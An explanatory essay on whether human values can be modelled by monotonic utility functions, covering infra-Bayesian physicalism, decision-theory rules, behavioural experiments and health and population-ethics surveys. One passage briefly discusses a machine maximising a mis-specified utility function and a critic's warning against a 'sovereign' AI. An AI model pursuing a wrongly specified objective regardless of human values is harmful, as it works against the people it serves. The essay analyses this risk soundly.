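# Monotonicity and Goodhart objections to modelling human values as a utility function

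## What does it mean to model values with a utility function, and what is a monotonicity principle?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Philosophers, economists and designers of artificial agents use utility functions to model what a person or a machine values. Some of these models include a monotonicity principle, which requires that an outcome with more of something (goods, options, running computations) is never worse than one with less. This requirement seems harmless for money but much less so for lives. Most people think that a world containing only a tortured person is worse than an empty world. A model in which an added life can never make things worse cannot represent that judgement, and can at most rank the two worlds as equal.

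The clearest case is infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a theory of agents by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. An agent in this theory cares about which computations the universe runs, and minds count as computations. By the agent's values, an additional computation can never make the world worse, even if it amounts to a life of suffering. A critical essay, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, says such an agent can only act as if no event had negative value. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier version and offers new definitions without it.

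Critics can raise two objections to modelling human values with such functions. The monotonicity objection is that the model assumes more is never worse, an assumption people do not share. No choice of numbers can make such a model fit someone who thinks some additions are bad. The Goodhart objection is that a model of values that is nearly right can fail badly once somebody maximises it, even if it allows more to be worse. It is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when people make the measure their target.

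### Preferences, utilities and losses

A model of values starts from a preference ordering, which ranks options by how desirable a person takes them to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent this ranking with numbers exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person likes one at least as much as the other. It is transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she also likes C at least as much as A.

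Philosophers dispute both transitivity and completeness. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would pay for a series of swaps that leaves her with what she started with, but less money. Completeness is harder to defend, because it is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

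The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She most prefers staying dry without an umbrella to carry, then staying dry with one, then getting wet. A utility function for her could assign these outcomes 10, 5 and 0. A loss function reverses the sign, so lower is better and the values become −10, −5 and 0. Kosoy and Appel use losses, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

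The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since it yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. According to expected utility theory, she should choose the act with the higher expected utility, which is taking the umbrella.

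If we keep her ranking but change the numbers to 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Under uncertainty, the gaps between the numbers therefore matter as well as their order. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the gaps with lotteries. For example, the walker could be offered a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. She is indifferent when the gamble's chance of the best outcome is one half if her utilities are 10, 5 and 0, or one third if they are 8, 4 and 2.

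Preferences over lotteries don't determine where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. So a negative utility doesn't by itself show that a world is net-negative. A world is net-negative for a person when she ranks it below the empty world, in which nothing exists, and rescaling the utilities doesn't change that ranking.

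### What the model is for

People build utility functions for different purposes, and an objection can rule out a model for one purpose but not for another. Economists often use them to describe or predict choices, so the models are judged against behaviour, with mixed results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations. A monotonic model used this way is wrong about anyone who would give something up to prevent a life of torture.

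The same mathematics can also serve as a theory of what it is rational to do. How people behave does not settle what is rational, since they may choose badly. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) is explicit that the principles of his own theory of this kind impose only conditions of consistency and do not dictate what anyone should value. By that standard, somebody who ranks the torture world below the empty one has made no mistake, since her ranking can be complete and transitive and her choices can maximise expected utility. Criticising her for violating a monotonicity principle requires a further premise, either about what is valuable or about how a rational agent must reason.

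Finally, engineers could give a machine a utility function to pursue. Errors probably do the most harm in this use. A person can decline bad advice and an economist can revise a bad forecast, but a machine that maximises the function works towards whatever the function ranks highest, even if the ranking is wrong. This use worries the critics of IBP most. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* draws only one firm conclusion about infinite worlds, which is that we should not build a "sovereign" AI that maximises some utility based on assorted philosophical assumptions.

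### Uncertainty without a single probability

The walker could calculate with a known chance of rain, but people often have no such figure. Bradley counts this among the main reasons the standard theory is incomplete. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which a person assigns no single probability. A modeller can represent it with a set of probability distributions, all of which the person takes seriously.

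A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows why a set of probability distributions might do better than a single one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) describe it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. Urn A holds fifty of each colour, but the subject knows nothing about the mixture in urn B. She may bet on the colour of a ball from either urn, and wins $100 if she is correct. Experimenters have found that subjects are indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability distribution fits this pattern. Preferring black from A to black from B implies that black has a probability below one half in urn B, and preferring red from A to red from B implies the same for red, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

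In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the subject has too little information about urn B to settle on one distribution, so she considers many and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility among them. If urn B might hold any mixture, the worst case for a bet on either colour is that the urn has no balls of that colour. Either bet on urn A still has an even chance of winning. Under this worst-case rule, she chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the set of distributions is highest.

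Like expected utility, the worst-case rule has an axiomatic foundation. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when some utility function and some set of distributions reproduce them under the rule. Under one of these axioms, uncertainty aversion, if she is indifferent between two acts, she must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. The mixture can appeal to her because it protects her against her own ignorance. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on with urn B, her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains.

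The walk gives a smaller calculation. Suppose that two forecasters disagree, one putting the chance of rain at 0.6 and the other at 0.2, and that the walker has no view about how far to trust either. With her original utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the expected utilities are:

| Act | Rain at 0.6 | Rain at 0.2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 4 | 8 | 4 |

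The rule uses only the last column, so she takes the umbrella. If she had given the forecasters equal weight, leaving it would have scored 6 and been the better choice. In terms of losses, the rule is to minimize her largest expected loss, which leads to the same choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), objects that the worst-case rule is too pessimistic. It describes a softer rule that scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst expected utilities. Under that rule, the walker would leave her umbrella at home if she put more than a quarter of the weight on the best case. Both rules reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one distribution. IBP derives its monotonicity principle from the strict worst-case rule and an assumption about which computations might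 be running.

### When more is never worse

Neither expected utility nor the worst-case rule ranks an option above another that dominates it. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. Neither of the walker's acts dominates the other, since carrying an umbrella is better in rain and worse in sunshine. A sound umbrella does dominate a leaking one of the same weight, because they are equally tiresome to carry on a dry day and only the sound one keeps her dry on a wet day.

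Gilboa and Schmeidler use the name monotonicity for a similar axiom, but theirs restricts how a person ranks acts, while a monotonicity principle in the sense used here restricts how she ranks outcomes. Under their axiom, if one act leads in every state of the world to an outcome she likes at least as much as the outcome of another act, she must like the first act at least as much. She can still rank the outcomes however she likes. Someone who dreads the torture world satisfies the axiom by ranking acts that lead there below acts that lead to the empty world.

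To state it exactly takes the idea of a partial order, a relation that places some outcomes above others and may leave some pairs unranked. (Formally, every outcome stands at or below itself, the relation is transitive, and two different outcomes never stand at or below each other.) Let *a* be a good life and *b* a life of torture, and consider the four worlds that these can make up: the empty world ∅, {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}. Order them by inclusion. The empty world lies below all the others and {*a*, *b*} lies above all the others, while {*a*} and {*b*} are unranked because neither contains the other. A utility function *u* is monotone on this order if it never falls on the way up:

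*u*(∅) ≤ *u*({*a*}) ≤ *u*({*a*, *b*}) and *u*(∅) ≤ *u*({*b*}) ≤ *u*({*a*, *b*}).

For a loss function the inequalities run the other way.

Someone who counts the good life as 5 and the life of torture as −8, and adds, gives the four worlds utilities of 0, 5, −8 and −3. Adding the life of torture lowers the total whether or not the good life is there, so her function is not monotone. Adding 100 to every utility makes them all positive, but the function is still not monotone, because the torture world at 92 is below the empty world at 100. The condition is demanding even with only four worlds. Of the 24 ways to rank them without ties, only two pass, because the empty world has to come last and the full one first, leaving only the order of {*a*} and {*b*} open.

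A monotonicity principle constrains a person's values only if the order on worlds is defined independently of her preferences. Suppose instead that one world counts as "above" another exactly when she likes it more. Any preferences that a utility function can represent would then satisfy the principle, because utility never falls as worlds rise in the order. Even the person who dreads torture would satisfy it, with the torture world at the bottom of the order.

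Economists usually order baskets of goods by quantity, so one basket lies above another if it holds at least as much of everything and more of something. Menus of options are ordered by set inclusion, as with the four worlds, and in IBP the order depends, roughly, on which computations the universe runs. The case for the monotonicity principle is stronger for some of these orders than for others. People can often give away surplus apples or ignore unwanted options, so having more does no harm, but a person living a life of torture cannot get rid of the torture or ignore it.

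## When do people's choices violate monotonicity?

In experiments, people often offer less money for more goods, choose to repeat the longer of two painful trials, and value a gamble below its worst possible prize. Some bank customers choose to lock away savings they could have kept accessible. These choices all violate a monotonicity principle, but they differ as evidence about what people value. Many people abandon such a preference once they can compare the options properly, which suggests they had made a mistake, while others keep it knowing exactly what they are giving up.

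### More goods

The principle for goods says that if basket *x* holds at least as much of everything as basket *y*, then *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). Satiation is the familiar exception. Suppose a guest who must finish whatever is on her plate values zero, one, two and three slices of cake at 0, 4, 6 and 3. The third slice makes her worse off. If she may leave cake on the plate, however, three slices are worth 6 to her, because she can eat two and stop. Someone who can discard goods at no cost values a basket at the best she could do with any part of it:

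*u*\*(*x*) = max { *u*(*y*) : *y* ≤ *x* }.

This function never falls as the basket grows, whatever *u* is. Economists call the assumption free disposal, and much of the case for monotonicity in goods depends on it.

Even with free disposal, people sometimes offer less for more. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. A buyer of the larger set could throw out the broken pieces and still have 31 good ones. Some students saw only one of the sets and others saw both. On average they were willing to pay:

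| | Larger set (31 intact of 40) | Smaller set (24 intact of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Students who saw both | $32.03 | $29.70 |

The same pattern appeared when 69 students priced ice cream. Students who saw only a seven-ounce serving, heaped over the top of a small cup, offered $2.26 for it. Those who saw only an eight-ounce serving, in a cup it didn't fill, offered $1.66. Students who saw both servings offered more for the eight ounces.

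Hsee argues that people who judge an option by itself rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. A shopper may have little idea what 31 good pieces of crockery are worth, but she can easily tell that a set with nine broken pieces is defective. If she sees both sets, she can compare the number of good pieces. Hsee grants that the students who saw only one set did not strictly violate dominance, since none of them knew about the other set. He also expects the effect to be weaker among people who know the trade, such as ice cream sellers. Experience may not prevent it, though, since the economist John List reported a similar "more is less" pattern in 2002 among professional sports card dealers.

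### More pain

With pain the principle runs the other way, since more of it should never be better. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, call their version temporal monotonicity. If *D* measures how bad an episode is and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the levels of pain at successive moments, then adding another painful moment at the end can only make the episode worse:

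*D*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *x*ₙ₊₁) > *D*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) whenever *x*ₙ₊₁ > 0.

The subjects were 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. Most students found the extra half-minute less painful than the first minute, but still unpleasant. About seven minutes after the second trial, the experimenter asked each student which trial he would repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication, 24 of 37 did.

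The choices fit a rule that people remember an episode by its worst and final moments. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that somebody had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8, although it contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. The average of the peak and final ratings is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer. In the cold-water experiment, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly.

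Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. Nothing the students said suggested a benefit that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the experimenters doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. One student, on comparing the durations, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Not all the students knowingly chose more pain, since six thought the long trial had been the shorter one and nine reported no difference in length.

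A rule that no addition makes things worse would conflict with temporal monotonicity. Under this rule, the students could prefer the long trial, but they could not regard the extra 30 seconds as bad, and it is that judgement that makes their choice look like a mistake.

### Better gambles

One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of money, it is at least as likely to pay that amount or more, and for some amount it is more likely to. The principle that people should prefer the dominant gamble, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom, takes a person's ranking of outcomes as given, in this case that more money is better. Violations therefore show that people sometimes fail to apply their own ranking, not that more money is bad for them.

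The psychologist Michael Birnbaum designed pairs of gambles in which the worse one looks better. In one pair, which he and Juan Navarrete used in 1998, the options are:

| Gamble | Prizes and probabilities |
|---|---|
| A | $96 (0.90), $14 (0.05), $12 (0.05) |
| B | $96 (0.85), $90 (0.05), $12 (0.10) |

Gamble A pays $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05. Gamble B pays $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.10. A dominates B because it has a higher chance of paying at least $96 (0.90 against 0.85) and at least $14 (0.95 against 0.90), and an equal chance of paying at least each of the other amounts. Yet about 70% of undergraduates chose B, which lists two large prizes where A lists one. Birnbaum later split A's $96 prize and B's $12 prize so that both gambles listed four prizes with the same probabilities,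 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. A then listed $96, $96, $14 and $12, and B listed $96, $90, $12 and $12. Most people chose A in this version.

Dominance also implies that a gamble is worth at least as much as its worst prize. Gneezy, List and Wu (2006), in *The Uncertainty Effect*, reported violations of this condition in experiments with more than 1,000 participants. On average, people would pay $26.10 for a $50 gift card from a bookshop, but only $16.12 for a gamble that gave either a $50 card or a $100 card with equal probability. As Rydval et al. note, the two prices came from different people. Several other teams have since found the effect. *Direct-Risk-Aversion* (2008) found it even when the people who priced the sure card also knew about the better one, which counts against the explanation that hearing about a $100 card makes a $50 card look poor.

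Unclear wording explains some of the violations. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, offered people $25 in cash or a $50 Amazon card, and 36.5% took the cash. When the alternative was a lottery between a $50 card and a $100 card, 61.5% took the cash. That fell to 44.7% when the description added that everybody would get at least a $50 card. A second survey described the lottery by its results (of every 100 players, 50 win the smaller card and 50 the larger), and people no longer preferred the cash more often when the alternative was the lottery. The effect also disappeared with real payments, although those were worth a dollar at most.

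Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016), in *When Risk is Weird*, suspect that people were reacting to an odd sale. Shops don't normally sell coin flips for gift cards, and a buyer might wonder what the seller knows that she doesn't. To separate oddness from risk, they asked 604 people to price cards that they would either buy outright, obtain with a token, or take from a locked box that they paid to open:

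| Prize | Bought outright | With a token | From a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 card | $43.50 | $31.64 | $29.44 |
| $50 or $100 card, even chances | not offered | $37.23 | $25.23 |
| $100 card | $86.49 | $65.93 | $51.47 |

People valued both gambles less than a $50 card bought outright, as in the original experiments. But they also valued a $50 card $12 to $14 less when it came with a token or a box that involved no risk. They valued the token gamble more than a risk-free token for its worst prize, and the box gamble somewhat less than a risk-free box for its worst prize, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mislavsky and Simonsohn conclude that unexplained features cause most, and perhaps all, of the effect. Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, also doubt that people irrationally dislike risk, and attribute the apparent dislike to questions that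 ask people to name a price. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ahler and Sood found the effect in a simple choice.

### More options

A menu is a set of options from which a person will choose later. Monotonicity here means that if menu *A* contains everything on menu *B*, then *A* is at least as good as *B*. The economist David Kreps made this an axiom in 1979. He had in mind a diner who reserves a table before she knows what she'll feel like eating. She may prefer a menu of fish and steak to a menu with only one of them, because she can decide on the night. If an extra dish doesn't appeal, she can ignore it.

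Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave an account in 2001 of people who can't ignore it. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves salad and burgers, because a burger on the menu will tempt her. They replace Kreps's axiom with a different condition, set betweenness: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, then the menu that combines them is no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. Together with standard axioms for preferences over lotteries, it yields a formula for the value of a menu:

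*V*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*), with *x* and *y* each ranging over the options in *A*.

Here *u* measures how good the person judges an option to be when she isn't facing it, and *v* measures how tempting it is. Suppose salad has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, while a burger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. Salad alone is worth 10 and a burger alone is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. With both available, she compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 3 and eats the salad, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 because resisting the burger takes self-control. If the burger's temptation rises to 8, she compares 10 with 12 and eats the burger, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a burger alone.

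Some people choose smaller menus. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin ran a field experiment, published in 2006, in which they offered 710 randomly chosen clients of a Philippine bank an account that would hold their savings until a date or a target sum of their choosing. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the only difference was the restriction on withdrawals. 202 clients opened one. Women who had been more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones in an earlier survey were more likely to open one, as the temptation explanation predicts. A client might also have wanted to keep the money from relatives, which is a different reason for wanting fewer options. Most clients declined, so the experiment shows only that some people want commitment.

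### When two monotonicity conditions conflict

Sometimes a person cannot satisfy one monotonicity condition without breaking another. *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) traces many disputes in decision theory to this conflict. It arises whenever a choice has two dimensions, such as risk and time, or risk and people, and someone must decide which to add up first.

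Ellsberg's urn B, with its unknown mixture of red and black balls, gives a small example. A correct bet on the colour of a ball again wins $100. A player can also toss a fair coin first, so there are two sides of the coin and two colours of ball. She might bet on red however the coin lands, let the coin choose her colour (red on heads, black on tails), or ignore the urn and bet on heads. The payoffs are:

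| Option | Heads, red | Heads, black | Tails, red | Tails, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Let the coin choose | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on heads | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose she uses the worst-case rule for the urn, which might hold any mixture, and ordinary averages for the coin. She can start with the coin, finding the worst case over the urn for each side and then averaging the two results. Or she can start with the balls, averaging over the coin for each colour and then finding the worst case over the urn. The order changes one of the values:

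| Option | Starting with the coin | Starting with the balls |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $0 | $0 |
| Let the coin choose | $0 | $50 |
| Bet on heads | $50 | $50 |

Monotonicity over the coin requires that replacing what happens on one side with something equally good leaves the whole equally good. She is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, so switching from red to black on tails should make no difference, but it adds $50 if she starts with the balls. Monotonicity over the balls imposes the same requirement on each colour. Whether the ball is red or black, choosing the colour by coin flip gives her an even chance of $100, and so does betting on heads. These two options should therefore be equally good, but they differ by $50 if she starts with the coin.

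No other rule would let her keep both conditions and still prefer the coin to the urn. Li and colleagues draw on a result that goes back to André Nataf in 1948. If her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, if more money in any cell is always better, and if both conditions hold, then the value of an option is the sum of separate values for its four cells. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the gains in value from winning in the four cells, in the order of the table. Indifference between the colours means *a* + *c* = *b* + *d*, and indifference between the sides of the coin means *a* + *b* = *c* + *d*. Subtracting these equations gives *b* = *c*. Betting on red, worth *a* + *c*, is then as good as betting on heads, worth *a* + *b*, so she cannot prefer the coin to the urn.

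Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of the worst-case rule starts with the balls, so a player who follows it can gain by tossing a coin. Li and colleagues think starting with the coin is more plausible. Heads and tails can't both happen, so what she would have won on heads cannot physically affect what she wins on tails. They admit that this ranking of the conditions is informal. The experiments they cite also have mixed results. Baillon, Halevy and Li showed in 2022 that subjects sometimes hedge in the way the coin allows, but two later teams found no hedging.

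The same conflict divides theories of fairness. Suppose only one of two equally deserving people can have a good. Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin for it may be better than giving it to one of them, although exactly one person gets it either way. This violates monotonicity over the outcomes of the coin toss. John Broome compared lotteries that give each person an even chance, and argued that it may be better for both to win or both to lose than for exactly one to win. This violates monotonicity over people, since each person's prospects are the same in both lotteries. Diamond and Broome could agree that giving anybody more is never worse. They disagree about how to combine the parts, so violating one of these monotonicity conditions does not show that either has made an error.

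### Withdrawn and endorsed violations

When a person sees that one of her preferences violates monotonicity, she may withdraw the violation by giving up the preference, or endorse it by keeping the preference. A model of her values can reasonably treat a withdrawn violation as a mistake and correct it, but correcting an endorsed violation replaces her values with somebody else's.

Hsee's dinnerware, Birnbaum's gambles and the uncertainty effect look like violations that people would withdraw, because they shrink or vanish when the comparison becomes clear. The evidence is indirect, because Hsee compared students who saw both sets with other students who saw one, and Ahler and Sood likewise gave different wordings to different people. These experiments show that fewer people violate monotonicity when they can see how it applies, but they don't show anyone changing their mind. If Mislavsky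 and Simonsohn are right, many buyers in the gift-card experiments made no mistake, since they were avoiding a suspicious sale rather than a better prize.

Side-by-side comparisons don't always reveal what is best for someone, either. Hsee points out that people usually consume things one at a time. Someone eating from an overfilled cup isn't thinking about the larger serving she could have had, and she may enjoy the smaller one more. Hsee and Zhang (2004) suggest that people may choose a tedious job at $70,000 over an interesting one at $60,000 even if the interesting job would make them happier. The layout of a comparison also matters. According to Li and colleagues, presenting the same payoffs coin first or ball first encourages people to respect different monotonicity conditions.

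The cold-water experiment is harder to classify. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain at the end of a medical procedure just to improve their memory of it. Yet patients who had been through the procedure both with and without the extra pain would generally prefer to repeat the longer version, and people usually give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference a doctor should follow.

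Commitment gives the best evidence of endorsement. The bank's clients knew that the account would restrict them, and the restriction was its benefit. Their choice could still be a bad one. In a 2020 paper, Anett John reported offering another group in the Philippines a savings plan with a penalty that they set themselves, and 55% defaulted and paid it. That suggests many had misjudged their self-control, but they may still have been right to think that temptation made them worse off.

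These cases differ largely in how easily people can discard or ignore what is added. A shopper can throw away the broken saucers, and a chance of a $100 card does no harm to somebody who would have been content with $50. Once people notice this, they have little reason to prefer less. A dieter can leave the burger on the counter, but resisting it takes effort, so seeing the two menus more clearly gives her no reason to change her mind.

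## Do people judge some lives and worlds worse than nothing?

Many people judge some lives and worlds worse than nothing. When asked about their own future, members of the public often tell researchers they would give up healthy years to avoid living on in severe ill health. People also tend to think that adding one miserable person to an empty world would make it worse. Both answers conflict with the claim that more existence is never worse. The first is mainly evidence about selfish preferences (those about one's own life), and the second is evidence about preferences over what happens to others.

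### How a state of health gets a negative value

Health economists assign a number to each state of health so that they can compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. *Drop Dead* (2020) points out that states worse than dead must therefore have negative values. *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* (Schneider, 2023) critically examines this convention, but moving the zero would not change which states people rank below death.

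The current method is the composite time trade-off. The respondent first chooses between ten years in the health state, followed by death, and a shorter time *t* in full health. The interviewer varies *t* until the respondent has no preference. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used this method to value life with a disease that blisters the skin. It then divided *t* by ten, so if the respondent has no preference at seven healthy years, the state is worth 0.7.

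Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state, so no positive *t* is low enough. For them the interviewer puts ten healthy years in front of the bad ones. The choice is now between ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and *t* healthy years. If *U* is the value of a year in the state, indifference means that

10 × 1 + 10 × *U* = *t*, so *U* = (*t* − 10)/10.

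A respondent who is indifferent at *t* = 5 gives the state a value of −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, at *t* = 0, where she would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the decade that follows.

This second choice directly tests monotonicity. The longer life contains the same ten healthy years, followed by ten more years. If more life were never worse, the longer life would be at least as good as ten healthy years, and nobody would accept fewer than ten healthy years in its place. Someone who accepts five is giving up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad years that follow.

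The formula assumes that every year counts equally, which may be false. If the second decade mattered to her only half as much as the first, *t* = 5 would imply a value of −1 instead of −0.5. Both values are negative, so the method is more reliable for showing that people think some states are worse than dead than for measuring how much worse.

### How low the values go

EQ-5D, one of the most widely used health questionnaires of this kind, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of severity for each, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 states. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of these states for *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) and used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises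 the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, adopted the new values on 27 August 2026.

Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared the new values with two earlier sets by applying them to national health surveys from 2014 (for the old UK set) and 2017 (for the other two):

| Value set | Value of the worst state | Adults in England scoring below zero |
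|---|---|---|
| Old UK set, three levels | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England set of 2018, five levels | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| New UK set, five levels | −0.567 | 1.2% |

The England set is the outlier, and NICE never recommended it. According to Cheng and colleagues, independent reviewers had concerns about how some interviews were conducted and how the modellers handled inconsistent answers, though others dispute these findings. Value sets also differ between countries. The worst state has a value of −0.848 in the Hungarian set, which *Psychometric properties of four FACE-Q Aesthetics scales* used to score cosmetic patients' health.

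The share of states with negative values varies even more than the lowest value. It was over a third in the old UK set and about 5% in the England set. For the new UK set, the averages in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (2026), by Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, allow a rough estimate. The mean value over all states is 0.322 and the variance is 0.084, and a normal curve with that mean and variance has about 13% of its area below zero. (The same shortcut gives 33% for the old UK set, which is close to the true figure.)

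An experiment on wording gives a similar share. In *Does context matter?*, people in three countries chose between health states, some of them after imagining that they were in palliative care with three months to live and little support. The states that came out worse than dead were:

| Country | No context | Palliative care, three months to live |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| UK | 12.2% | 24.6% |
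| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |

A change of scenario can therefore double the share or more, but none of the scenarios brought it to zero.

Some of these differences might reflect careless answers. Rowen and colleagues partly guarded against this by letting respondents point out values they would reconsider and excluding those values, so people had a chance to withdraw the negative values that remain. These values are still averages, so some respondents may have preferred the worst state to death even though its average value was −0.567.

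These numbers affect real decisions. A treatment that gives a patient one more year in a state worth −0.5 reduces her total by half a healthy year, so longer life can count as a harm on this scale. The choice of value set also matters for states well above zero. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values and found that the cost per quality-adjusted year gained rose by an average of 61% for non-cancer treatments that improve life without lengthening it.

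### Patients, doctors and the public

The values come from members of the public, most of whom have to imagine the worst states. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) requires the use of public values so that they reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the population. Cheng and colleagues report that 1.2% of adults score below zero, but those adults only described their health, and the scores are based on other people's preferences. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 1.2% of adults would rather be dead. The survey also left out care homes and other communal establishments, where severe ill health is probably more common.

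Patients often rate life with a chronic condition higher than healthy people expect to. Patients adapt, and healthy people may think too much about what they would lose and too little about what would remain. The public's values therefore probably overstate how many health states people would find worse than being dead if they lived in them. Adaptation is a weaker reason to dismiss the public's values for states of severe, unrelieved pain.

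*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* cites several studies in which people, including physicians, judged a permanent vegetative state worse than death. It warns against concluding that such patients would rather be dead, because people may not mean "worse than death" literally. The time trade-off is less open to this doubt because respondents have to say what they would give up.

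Doctors judge suffering that they see in patients but do not experience themselves. Nearly all the professionals interviewed for *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* regarded intractable suffering as worse than death, and every one of them could think of patients who had seemed worse off than dead. *Surrogate Wars* discusses conflicts in which relatives insist on further treatment although clinicians think no benefit could outweigh the patient's suffering. A doctor's belief that a patient would be better off dead is therefore much weaker evidence of what the patient prefers than of what the doctor thinks.

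### Adding people to a world

Experiments on whole populations ask about the lives of strangers. The closest to the choice between an empty world and a torture world is by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*. They asked 369 Americans to imagine adding one person either to an empty world or to a world of ten billion people whose lives were neither good nor bad. The new person was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, with "a life full of suffering and misery". Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average ratings were:

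| Person added | To an empty world | To a full world |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.14 |

A person who accepted the monotonicity principle would never answer below 4. The average answers for the unhappy person are well below 4, and lowest when the world starts empty. People seem to have understood the questions, since only seven chose the option that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

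Participants thought that adding the unhappy person was about as bad as adding the happy person was good. They disagreed with the many philosophers who find it intuitive that creating a happy person is neutral. Counting suffering as bad at all was enough to violate monotonicity, even without giving it special weight.

Averages don't show how many people hold a view. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears in which 69% of respondents thought that, if everyone's life is bad, a smaller population is better than a larger one.

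In another experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some with experiences like falling in love and the rest with experiences like being tortured. On average, they thought about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. Someone who thought a world was never worse than no world would set no such requirement.

It is less clear what the figure of 76% measures, since participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than love. Caviola and colleagues therefore gave a second group a scale from −100 to +100 and varied how happy and unhappy the people were. The share of happy people that this group required was:

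| | Extreme suffering | Mild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% | 62% |
| Mild happiness | 82% | 65% |

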